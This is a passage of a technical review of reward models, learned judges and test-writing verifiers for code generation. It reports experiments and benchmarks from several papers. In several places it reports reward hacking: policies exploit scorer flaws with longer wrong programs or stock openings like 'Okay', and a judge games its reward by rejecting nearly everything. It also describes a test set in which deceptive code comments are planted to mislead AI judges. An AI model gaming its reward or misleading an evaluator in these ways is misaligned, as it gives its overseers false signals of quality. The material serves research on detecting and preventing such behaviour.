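Because CodeScaler scores programs without running tests, it can also be used for training on problems that have no tests. The team generated 20,000 new problems, combined them with DeepCoder's 24,000, and trained the 8B generator again. With CodeScaler as the reward, the generator reached 39.6%, 14.6 points above the untrained model but only one point above the run on DeepCoder alone. Most of that extra point came from Codeforces problems.

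Two earlier reward models did badly in the same 44,000-problem run. With the original Skywork model, responses rapidly became very long and training collapsed. The reward fell sharply too, so this was not ordinary overoptimisation. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 31.0%. With AceCodeRM, the scorer from ACECODER, performance declined throughout training, and the reported result was 32.4%.

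### Data, labels and safeguards

CodeScaler changed both the reward model's training data and how its scores were used. One ablation separates the effects of these two changes for the 8B generator on DeepCoder.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 18.5% | 23.2% | 67.6% | 8.0% | 29.3% |
| Skywork with safeguards | 20.7% | 27.5% | 69.8% | 10.0% | 32.0% |
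| CodeScaler with safeguards | 24.8% | 33.9% | 75.9% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| Tests | 23.6% | 32.0% | 76.0% | 16.4% | 37.0% |

The safeguards account for 2.7 points and the new training data for 6.6. With the safeguards alone, Skywork remained five points short of the test reward. No run tested CodeScaler without the safeguards, so they could matter more or less for this better scorer than for Skywork. For example, they may make up for the lack of crude early failures in CodeScaler's training pairs.

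Zhu and colleagues also built the scorer's pairs from a generator trained on KodCode, then used this scorer and the DeepCoder one to train generators on rStarCoder. Generators trained with the DeepCoder scorer did better by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 on CodeContests and 4.4 on Codeforces. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to DeepCoder's verified tests, although the two datasets also contain different problems. No experiment compares pairs from a generator in training with pairs from a fixed one, so the benefit of on-policy data is plausible but unmeasured.

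The evidence for strict labels is weaker than the averages suggest. The team trained a second scorer that counted programs as correct if they passed more than 70% of the tests. Used as the reward, this looser scorer averaged 37.9%, compared with 38.6% for the strict one. It did better on CodeContests (35.0% against 33.9%) and Codeforces (21.4% against 19.6%), but its average was lower because it scored almost five points worse on MBPP. Partial credit may help with hard contest problems, where fully correct programs are rare.

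When reranking eight programs to choose the best one, the strict version led 42.9% to 42.4%. A separate comparison in the paper lists 44.2% for what appears to be the same strict scorer, so this half-point lead is weak evidence that the strict version is better.

In that separate comparison of several scorers, the middle column gives the average for an 8B generator trained on each scorer's rewards, and the last column gives the average when each scorer picks one of eight programs.

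| Scorer | As a training reward | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 29.3% | 41.2% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 33.2% | 40.5% |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 38.6% | 44.2% |

The two smaller CodeScaler models are better rewards than Skywork but worse rerankers. This goes further than SWE-RM's experiments, which showed that two scorers can rerank equally well but differ as rewards. The safeguards explain only part of this result, since Skywork reached just 32.0% with them.

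CodeScaler also chooses among programs faster than CURE, a method that has the generator write unit tests and picks the program that passes the most. The team describes the accuracy of the two as comparable. On 467 Codeforces problems, writing and running CURE's tests took 3.2 seconds per problem, while scoring with CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds. Both figures leave out the time to generate the eight programs, so the whole process speeds up by less than a factor of ten.

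Training on Python programs did not noticeably harm the scorer on other tasks. On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, its accuracy rose from 80.6% to 83.0% on chat and from 75.0% to 79.9% on mathematics, and fell by 0.1 points on safety. It also matched or beat Skywork as a reranker in all five languages tested, including C++, Java and Go, though never by more than two points. This is evidence against the worry that narrow training data would harm the scorer, but here a general-purpose scorer was trained further on a broad sample of failures, and a set of only its worst mistakes would be narrower.

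Zhu and colleagues extended one run from 250 to 650 steps to check for overoptimisation. Both the scores and the share of correct programs kept rising. But when they analysed the scorer's mistakes, they found a weakness that a generator could exploit. In 347 groups, the top-scored program was wrong, and these programs were 28% longer than the correct ones that scored highest in other groups.

One of their examples is an ideal hard negative. The task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls that move all the black balls in a row of black and white ones to the right. A short, correct program scans the row from left to right and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already passed. A wrong program more than twice as long scans from right to left, so it solves the opposite task of moving the black balls to the left. The correct program scored 3.97 and the wrong one 7.53.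 In a second round of training, this pair would have a weight of 0.97.

### Searching for overrated answers

Waiting for a generator to find such errors by chance is slow. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to find them. They studied general chat answers, not code, so they had no tests to identify bad answers. Instead, they looked for answers that two reward models scored very differently.

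The searching policy receives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is the second one. T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives the starting model's answers to prompt x, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse. The policy therefore has to find answers that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores very low. With λ between 8 and 12, a low score from R₂ counts for much more than an especially high score from R₁.

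The search found weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the overrated answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The team also trained ordinary policies on each reward model for three times the optimal time. The reward models overrated these policies' answers in only 18% to 24% of cases. This suggests that a method like RewardRanker's, which relies on whatever PPO produces, would miss many of the errors that a directed search can find.

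To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each overrated answer with a better-than-average answer from the starting model. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as conventionally trained policies did. In the experiments where a larger reward model stood in for human judgment, the policies' best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and more gradual decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as a conventional run.

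Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The team suspects that the attacks are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them. The reward model's overall score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, but its score for ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%.

The search also can't find an error that both reward models share. Two models trained on the same pairs of working and crashing programs would probably both overrate B. For code, test results could replace the second reward model, so that the policy is rewarded for programs that the first model scores highly but that fail the tests. This search would also find correct programs that the tests wrongly reject.

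### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had left to later work, again on general instructions, not code. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model chose the better answer to each, and a new reward model learned from these choices. PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, which is tiny by current standards. Most settings used eight random seeds.

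They varied what carries over from one round to the next:

| | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All rounds, newest only, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward | Newest model, average score of all models, lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Original model, latest policy, or a blend | The original was most robust |

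Every way of combining the data was better than a single round. With one round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive. Keeping all the data had the biggest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200. Much of that advantage probably comes from the amount of data, since by the fourth round this option trains on four times as many comparisons as the others. The fixed-size sample, which had the same variety without the extra data, was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone.

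Combining reward models helped more when the team increased the models' size to 160 million parameters. Averaging the scores, or using the lowest one, then worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

Starting each round from the latest policy worked worst. If a policy overoptimised in one round, the problem carried over to the next, and the reduced variety in its answers made it hard to correct. On average, these policies never scored above zero on the gold reward in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the weights gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs. Gao and colleagues assumed that each stage continues from the previous one when they estimated the benefit of retraining. That may still work if every stage ends before correctness starts to fall, which these 6,000-step runs did not ensure.

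By these standards, RewardRanker was right to keep the old data and restart the policy. But gains in the experiment flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every setting. Wolf and colleagues also explain why the rounds need not converge. A proof of convergence would require that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's answers, but PPO can turn a small change in reward into a very different policy.

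More recently, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write replies to counselling patients and catalogued how it exploited the reward model. For instance, about 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". They then retrained the reward model on its original 30,000 comparisons plus 15,000 new pairs that ranked the reply with an exploit lower. A policy trained on the new reward model still improved at first on an outside benchmark and then got worse while its reward-model scores kept rising, and most of its exploits were different from the earlier ones. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so this measure reflected neither what had changed nor what was still wrong.

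How long a repair lasts may depend on how far the policy had trained when it supplied the data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used corrected reward functions to train new policies in simulations of traffic, epidemics and blood-sugar control. The new policies were close to optimal, but in the blood-sugar task they got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

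*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate rounds by updating the reward model at every step of policy training. It works on mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. On one benchmark, 345 of the 360 answers that the program accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 correct answers, mostly because of unusual formatting. *Cooper* therefore uses accepted answers as correct examples but doesn't treat rejected ones as wrong. For wrong examples, another language model rewrites a correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. This keeps correct answers out of the wrong examples, but those examples are no longer the policy's own mistakes, so they may not cover the reward model flaws that the policy is currently exploiting. The method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.54%. With RewardRanker's approach, the equivalent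 precaution would be to check each high-scoring failure against a second set of tests before training the scorer to reject it.

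## Rerankers that are themselves trained by reinforcement learning

RewardRanker uses reinforcement learning to train the generator, while its scorer learns from labelled pairs of programs. Reinforcement learning can also train the reranker itself. The policy is then a judge, a language model that reads a task and several finished programs, reasons about them in text and picks one. It earns a reward if that program passes all the tests. Training requires test results for every program, but the trained judge can choose among programs without running any of them.

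Suppose the judge writes 16 verdicts on programs A, B and C from the second-largest example, and four verdicts correctly name A. Those four receive a reward of 1 and the other twelve receive 0. GRPO turns these rewards into about +1.73 and −0.58, so training makes the whole text of the four correct verdicts more likely, including the reasoning before the answer. In one of them, the judge may have worked through [3, 5, 5] and noticed that B returns 5. Another may have been a lucky guess, which receives the same reward because the reasoning isn't graded.

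### Easy comparisons in training, hard ones in testing

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built a controlled test of this design. The following figures come from the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*; the first version appeared in January 2026.

The team took 4,903 contest problems with reliable tests and had eight open models write programs for them in Python, C++ and Java. They arranged the programs in lists of two to five, each from a single generator and with exactly one program that passes every test. The training set has 50,000 easy lists, in which the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests. Four fairly weak generators, with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, wrote the programs in these lists.

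The judges then faced four sets of lists, all built from problems that were not in the training data:

- easy lists from the same weak generators;
- easy lists from stronger generators, with 27 to 70 billion parameters;
- lists from the weak generators in which the wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests;
- the first set again with deceptive text added, such as a comment on a wrong program claiming that it is the official solution, or one on the correct program saying that a junior developer wrote it.

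A list with A and C could appear in the training set. B passes every test where the largest number occurs only once, so a list with A and B would more likely belong with the near-correct programs.

The judges started from versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per verdict. The table shows how often they picked the correct program. Random choice scores 32.1%, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

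| Judge | Weak generators | Strong generators | Near-correct programs | Deceptive text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 44.4% |
| 7B | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| 14B | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% | 80.5% |

The 14B judge loses only about four points when the programs come from stronger generators, some of them much larger than the judge, but it loses 21 points on near-correct programs. Part of the 21-point loss comes from verdicts that didn't end with an answer in the required format, which made up 9.6% of verdicts on near-correct programs, compared with 2.3% on the ordinary easy lists. When the judge did answer in the required format on near-correct programs, it was right 74% of the time. Some verdicts may lack a usable answer because the judge ran out of tokens on the hardest comparisons, so a higher limit might help.

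The lists also make the task easier because the prompt states that exactly one program is correct, so the judge can find it by eliminating the others. A real batch may contain several correct programs or none, and the judge has no way to reject all of them.

### Which parts of the training matter

The full method takes a lot of compute because the judge writes 16 long verdicts for every list at every step. Venkatkrishna and colleagues therefore removed one part at a time.

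The paper removed on-policy training by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed collection of paired verdicts, one right and one wrong. It removed negatives by using a version of RAFT, which learns only from the judge's correct verdicts. A negative here is a wrong *verdict*, whereas the hard negatives in RewardRanker are wrong programs. It removed long reasoning by starting from the ordinary Qwen2.5 models and limiting each verdict to 4,096 tokens. The first three columns of percentages are averages over the four test sets. The costs are the paper's cost per step multiplied by its 781 training steps, at an assumed price of $10.60 per GPU-hour.

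| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 14B, near-correct programs | Cost of 14B training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% | 66.8% | $28,900 |
| No on-policy training | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% | 67.6% | $5,500 |
| No negatives | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% | 65.2% | $10,100 |
| No long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% | 44.2% | $7,400 |

Dropping on-policy training lowers accuracy by 23.3 points at 1.5B but only 6.7 at 14B. The 1.5B judge then does worse than random choice, mainly because it often never finished its verdict. The software could read an answer in only 43% of its verdicts. About 49% of those answers were right, compared with 45% for the fully trained 1.5B judge, though the readable ones may come from easier lists. On-policy training therefore seems to have taught the small judge more about finishing its verdicts than about comparing programs. At 14B, over 99%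 of the DPO judge's verdicts were readable, so the drop in accuracy reflects worse choices.

Dropping negatives lowers scores by 12.1, 12.3 and 13.3 points at the three sizes, or about 12.6 on average. At 1.5B, the drop again comes mostly from unfinished verdicts; 73% were readable, and 44% of those were right. In the larger models, training on correct verdicts alone was unstable, and the reward stopped rising or fell. One cause was probably overfitting to easy lists, which supply most of the correct verdicts. When the team used every correct verdict instead of at most five per list, the 14B judge averaged only 51.2%.

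On near-correct programs, removing negatives lowers the 14B judge's score by only 1.6 points, and removing on-policy training does not lower it. The full method's advantage at 14B is largest on deceptive text. Adding such text lowers the fully trained judge's score by 4.4 points, the DPO judge's by 11.5 and the RAFT judge's by 13.5.

Long reasoning helps larger judges more. Removing it lowered the score by 9 points at 1.5B, 15 at 7B and 26 at 14B. That comparison also changed the starting model, but raising only the token limit, from 4,096 to 16,384, showed a similar pattern, with gains of 6.6, 13.7 and 17.9 points at the same three sizes. A majority vote over several verdicts helped a little, but never made up for leaving out part of the training.

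Each of these results comes from a single training run. Venkatkrishna and colleagues repeated the comparison on another 7B model, Olmo 3, and again found that the full method did best (76.1%) and that removing long reasoning lowered the score most (to 57.3%). DPO at 14B looks like the best tradeoff, since it scores 6.7 points lower but uses about a fifth of the resources.

### From artificial lists to real batches

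The team also tested the judges on ordinary best-of-n selection. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and each judge chose one program per problem. A random choice was correct 15.6% of the time. The best judge, the fully trained 14B model, was correct 24.8% of the time. Choosing a correct program whenever there was one among the 16 would have given 26.2%.

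The judge therefore picked a correct program for about 95% of the problems that had one, well above its 80.5% on the artificial lists. The batches were easier because, on problems with at least one correct program, about 60% of the candidates were correct on average, so even a random choice would usually have succeeded. The other 74% of problems had no correct program to pick.

This leaves little room for a better judge with this generator. The DPO-trained 14B judge reached 23.8%, one point less, and the 95% margin of error on each score is about 2.6 points. With a weak generator, the additional $23,000 of training would improve the choice of programs very little. It might help more with a generator that writes many near-correct programs.

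*Aletheia* provides less evidence about using the judge as a reward model. The team had the judges compare every pair of programs in a list, then measured how closely the resulting ranking matched a ranking by share of tests passed. On a scale where 0 is an uninformative ranking and 1 a perfect one, the best judge averaged 0.52, and 0.31 on near-correct programs. The team did not train a generator on these verdicts, and the SWE-RM results show that a good reranker can still make a bad reward.

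### Learning to write tests

A judge that only reads a program has to predict its behaviour without running it. Another approach trains the verifier to write tests, which the software then runs on the candidates. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *CVeDRL* with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

In training, the model sees a problem and a correct solution and writes a set of unit tests. A response in the wrong format earns −1. One in the right format earns 1 plus

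$$r = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the tests crash} \\ -1 - (1 - D) & \text{if an expected output is wrong} \\ \dfrac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}\,(1 + D) & \text{if the solution passes.} \end{cases}$$

Here c is the share of the solution's branches that the tests run, and D, between 0 and 1, estimates how complicated the solution is. The exponential makes the last few branches worth more than the first few. With α = 3, for example, coverage of 50% gives 0.18, 90% gives 0.73 and 100% gives 1, before the difficulty factor is applied.

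The system runs every candidate on the generated tests and picks the one that passes the most. Shi and colleagues tried this with up to 100 candidates and 100 sets of tests. GPT-4o-mini's score on MBPP+, the version of MBPP with extra tests, rose from 71.3% to 76.9%. The weaker Llama3-8B's score on HumanEval+ rose from 53.4% to 72.1%, but only to 55.8% when the tests came from the same 0.6B model before training.

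CVeDRL's main comparison is with CodeRM-8B, which learned to write tests by imitating examples. CVeDRL did better in all twelve combinations of generator and benchmark, but never by more than 1.8 points, and in one case by only 0.01. These margins are surprisingly small given how much more accurate CVeDRL's tests are. On MBPP+, correct solutions passed 83.7% of CVeDRL's tests and only 44.7% of CodeRM's.

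A likely explanation is that the reward never uses a wrong program. A test earns reward when a correct solution passes it, whether or not any wrong program would fail it. In the example of finding the second-largest value, a test on [4, 9, 1] runs all of program A, a single line without branches, so it gets full marks for coverage. Program B passes it too. The reward does not favor [3, 5, 5], which would separate the two programs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests filter out incorrect code well but are weak at distinguishing correct solutions.

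The same gap appears in their theory. It assumes that a test catches a mistake whenever it runs the faulty branch and expects the right output. A single test then raises confidence in a program that passes it only if the chance p that its expected output is right satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

At 97% coverage, p must exceed about 51%. For CodeRM's tests, p is below this threshold on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, yet they select programs almost as well as CVeDRL's tests do. Every test runs B's faulty line, but only tests with a repeated largest number reveal the fault.

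With both the exponential and the difficulty term added, the share of tests on MBPP+ that correct solutions passed rose from 69.5% to 83.7%. But the paper lists two responses per prompt, and in a group of two, GRPO gives the better response +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between their rewards. The two terms change the size of the rewards but rarely their order, so they should have had almost no effect. Either the runs used larger groups than the paper lists, or the improvement has some other cause.

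CVeDRL's main advantage is that it needs little compute. Training took about 48 hours on two A100 GPUs. The abstract reports inference over 20 times faster than CodeRM's, but that figure is tokens per second divided by the number of parameters, which favors a small model. The measured time per step fell from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds, a factor of 2.7.

### Rewarding tests that break wrong programs

The obvious remedy is to include wrong programs in the reward. Some earlier systems did this by training a test writer alongside a code generator. *RM-RF* (2026) describes one such system, UTRL, in which the test writer learns to catch bugs in the generator's programs and the generator learns to pass the tests.

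*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits this training into two stages. In the first, a test gets a reward of 1 if its expected output matches that of a correct reference solution. In the second, it must also make a wrong program fail. The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts, since the same model learns to write both programs and tests. A test on [4, 9, 1] with the expected output 4 would get 1 in the first stage. In the second stage, with B as the wrong program, it would get 0, while a test on [3, 5, 5] with the expected output 3 would get 1.

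The order matters because the second reward is hard to earn, and a model that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. When a 1.5B model was trained on the second reward from the start, its reward stayed close to zero for a long time.

Xu and colleagues compared the resulting tests with InternLM2-7B-reward, a general reward model that scores programs without running them. They used best-of-16 on TACO, a collection of contest problems, and best-of-32 on LiveCodeBench. Each candidate contributed just one test, and every candidate ran on all the tests.

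| Generator, 7B | Benchmark | One program | Chosen by reward model | Chosen by its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | TACO | 14.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| After training | TACO | 24.1% | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Before training | LiveCodeBench | 28.6% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| After training | LiveCodeBench | 37.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |

Before training, the model's own tests were much worse than the reward model on TACO. After training, they were better on both TACO and LiveCodeBench. The advantage shrank when the benchmark's public example tests filtered the candidates first. On LiveCodeBench, the model's tests then reached 54.8%, compared with 53.4% for the reward model.

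The paper also gives an upper bound on the chance that wrong tests or bad luck lead to a wrong choice. With N candidates, at least one of them correct, and K tests, it is at most

$$(N - 1)\, e^{-K(\delta - \alpha)^2 / 2}.$$

Here α is the share of tests whose expected output is wrong, and δ is the lowest rate, across the wrong candidates, at which a test is right and makes the candidate fail. The bound requires δ to be larger than α, so both stages are useful, the first because it lowers α and the second because it raises δ. The guarantee is weak, however. With 16 candidates and a difference of 0.3 between δ and α, it takes 127 tests to bring the chance of a wrong choice below 5%, while the experiments on TACO used 16 tests. One program like B in the batch can also make δ very small, because δ is set by the wrong candidate that is hardest to catch.

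### Searching for inputs on which programs disagree

A model has to know the right output to write a complete test for a contest problem, and finding that output can be as hard as solving the problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking the model only for an input.

The verifier is an agent that receives a problem and two candidate programs. Over several turns, it can run code, look at the results and revise its guess about where the programs differ. It ends by writing a small program that prints one input. The reward does not depend on which candidate is right. It is 1 if the two candidates give different outputs on this input, 0 if they give the same output, and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules or is missing.

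The verifier first learned by imitation from about 60,000 successful attempts by a 235-billion-parameter model. It then trained with GRPO for 400 steps on 10,000 pairs, chosen mainly because few inputs separate them. The verifier has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

To choose a program, the software runs every candidate on every input. For each input, it groups the candidates by output and gives one vote to each member of the largest group. The candidate with the most votes is selected. The table shows the results with 64 candidates per problem from a 30B generator. The two methods that run code used 512 inputs per problem.

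| Choice by | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| Reward model, without running code | 61.9% | 68.0% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| Votes on random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Votes on the verifier's inputs | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

Random inputs account for much of the gain, and on OJBench for almost all of it. The verifier adds the most on Codeforces problems, at 6.3 points. The reward model does no better than chance overall. With a stronger 235B generator, the reward model's results got worse on all five benchmarks as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, while the verifier's improved on all five. But this reward model was Skywork, a general-purpose model not trained to judge contest programs. Ma and colleagues did not test a reasoning judge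 like *Aletheia*'s, which would be a much stronger baseline.

They tried general models in place of the verifier. One was a 30B reasoning model from the same family, which could run code but had no training for this task. With candidates from the 235B generator and 64 inputs per problem, it raised LiveCodeBench from 74.7% to 78.8%, about half of the improvement from the trained verifier, which reached 82.4%. No selection result separates the effect of the imitation from that of the reinforcement learning.

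Selection takes a lot of compute because each input requires a separate run of the agent, so the full procedure needs 512 runs per problem. Most of the benefit comes with far fewer inputs. For the 235B generator, going from 64 inputs to 512 added 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on OJBench.

The verifier also found mistakes that the benchmarks' own tests had missed. In one problem, two neighbouring numbers are repeatedly removed from a list, each removal scores the difference between them, and the task is to find the highest possible total. Two candidates passed all the benchmark's tests, but on the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96], one printed 159 and the other 167. The correct answer is 159. The second program got it wrong because it sometimes pairs numbers that can never become neighbours.

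Here the disagreement shows only that at least one program is wrong. The vote then treats the most common output as right. If six of ten candidates share program B's mistake, those six will return 5 on the input [3, 5, 5] and the other four will return 3, so B will win the vote on that input. A judge that had read the word "distinct" could still choose A.

### What running the code adds

Running a program reveals things that are hard to determine by reading it, such as the exact output after thousands of loop iterations, or whether the program crashes or takes too long on a large input. Execution is also unaffected by the deceptive text in *Aletheia*, which consists entirely of comments and claims that don't change the output.

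*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much being able to run code helps a judge. Its judge, Arbiter, receives a single program and decides whether it is correct. If Arbiter rejects the program, it should also supply an input on which the program fails, and the training software checks the input against a reference solution. A rejection earns a reward of at most 0.2 without such an input and up to 1 with one, while correctly accepting a program earns 1.

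The evidence has to count for so much because the judge largely stopped gathering it when the team rewarded the verdict alone. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, it could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on other problems stayed between 56% and 58%.

On wrong programs from two contest benchmarks, the untrained 35B model found a failing input for 16.1% when it could only read the code, and for 40.6% when it could also run it. Training raised this to 62.7%. Running code helped the untrained model much less in judging whether a program was correct. On the harder half of one benchmark, where two thirds of the programs are wrong, it raised accuracy only from 64.6% to 65.3%, slightly less than rejecting every program would have scored. Training raised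 accuracy to 84.5%. Being able to run code is therefore of limited use to a judge that hasn't learned how to draw conclusions from the results.

Some of the wrong programs had passed their contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Arbiter broke 50.7% of these programs, so it can find errors in programs that would have earned the full test-based reward.

Deng and colleagues also tried an extra penalty for accepting wrong programs. On the same harder half, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out. The stricter judge would be the better choice for someone who can sample many programs and submit a random accepted one.

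A strong enough model can find many of these errors just by reading the code. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a failing input for 75.7% of the wrong programs this way, a much higher rate than Arbiter achieved with tools and training.

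## Whether a separate reranker catches what the reward model missed

Sorokin and colleagues present reranking as a way to deal with errors that the reward model overlooks during PPO. This can work only if four premises hold:

- The reranker makes different mistakes from the reward model.
- Its mistakes are still different on programs from a generator that has trained against the reward model.
- At least one candidate is correct.
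- The generator has not also trained against the reranker.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose a generator writes 100 wrong programs, the reward model accepts 20 of them, and a reranker then checks those 20. If the reranker accepts 20% of wrong programs and its mistakes are independent of the reward model's, 4 remain. If it shares some of the reward model's weaknesses and accepts 60% of the 20, 12 remain. If it is the same network with the same cutoff, all 20 remain.

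In all three cases the reranker could accept 20 of the original 100 wrong programs, so its false acceptance rate alone would not reveal the difference. Someone has to run both scorers on the same wrong programs and count how many both accept. If each scorer accepts a share f of the wrong programs and both accept a share q, the correlation between their mistakes is

$$\varphi = \frac{q - f^2}{f(1 - f)}.$$

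This value is 0 for the independent reranker, 0.5 for the one that leaves 12 wrong programs, and 1 for the same network. The table also includes 100 correct programs, and each scorer accepts 90% of them. The table assumes that two separate scorers reject correct programs independently.

| Reranker | Wrong programs left | Correct programs left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 | 82% |
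| Independent | 4 | 81 | 95% |
| Some shared weaknesses | 12 | 81 | 87% |
| Same network | 20 | 90 | 82% |

These figures describe a generator that has not yet trained against the reward model. Training raises the share of programs that the reward model accepts, so eventually it may accept almost all of the wrong programs that remain. If all 100 wrong programs resemble the 20 it originally accepted, the independent reranker accepts 20 of them, the reranker with shared weaknesses accepts 60, and the same network accepts all 100.

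In RewardRanker's first round, the same network serves as the reward model and the reranker. Reranking with it can still improve on sampling a single program, because the generator also writes programs that the network scores low, but the network can't catch errors it missed as a reward model.

Only a retrained scorer can score programs differently from the one that supplied the reward. RewardRanker's second scorer could catch the first PPO generator's errors, but the method then uses that scorer as the reward model for a new generator. If the same scorer also ranks the new generator's programs, the reward model and the reranker are again the same network. To keep them separate, Sorokin and colleagues would have to use the newest scorer only for ranking.

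### Judges with the same weaknesses

A reranker from a different company can still make many of the same mistakes as the reward model. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, carry only about two effective votes. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite this finding in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

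The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

This gives 2.18 for nine judges and 1.44 for two, and at this correlation adding more judges could never raise the value above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect less than one such item. A majority vote was 72.0% accurate, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the vote would have reached about 94% if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently.

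If the two scorers in the example had this correlation, the reranker would accept about 10 of the 20 wrong programs instead of 4. The real figure for code could be higher or lower. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items in this test, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable answers to unclear questions. Whether a program returns the right output is usually less debatable.

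Scorers also tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, none of which tested code. Models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The paper measured gain as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. For a single problem, this is the precision ceiling minus p, so the earlier scorer with a ceiling of 66% and a generator at 30% would have a gain of 36 points.

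The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already do much of the checking while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that misses a mistake on its first check is likely to miss it again on a second.

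The team also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. The more similar the generator's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the two models came from different families. This is a correlation among existing models, and similar pairs may also differ from other pairs in ability. RewardRanker may still have this problem, because its generator and scorer are both DeepSeek-Coder models.

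Using a reranker from a different model family than the reward model may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models.

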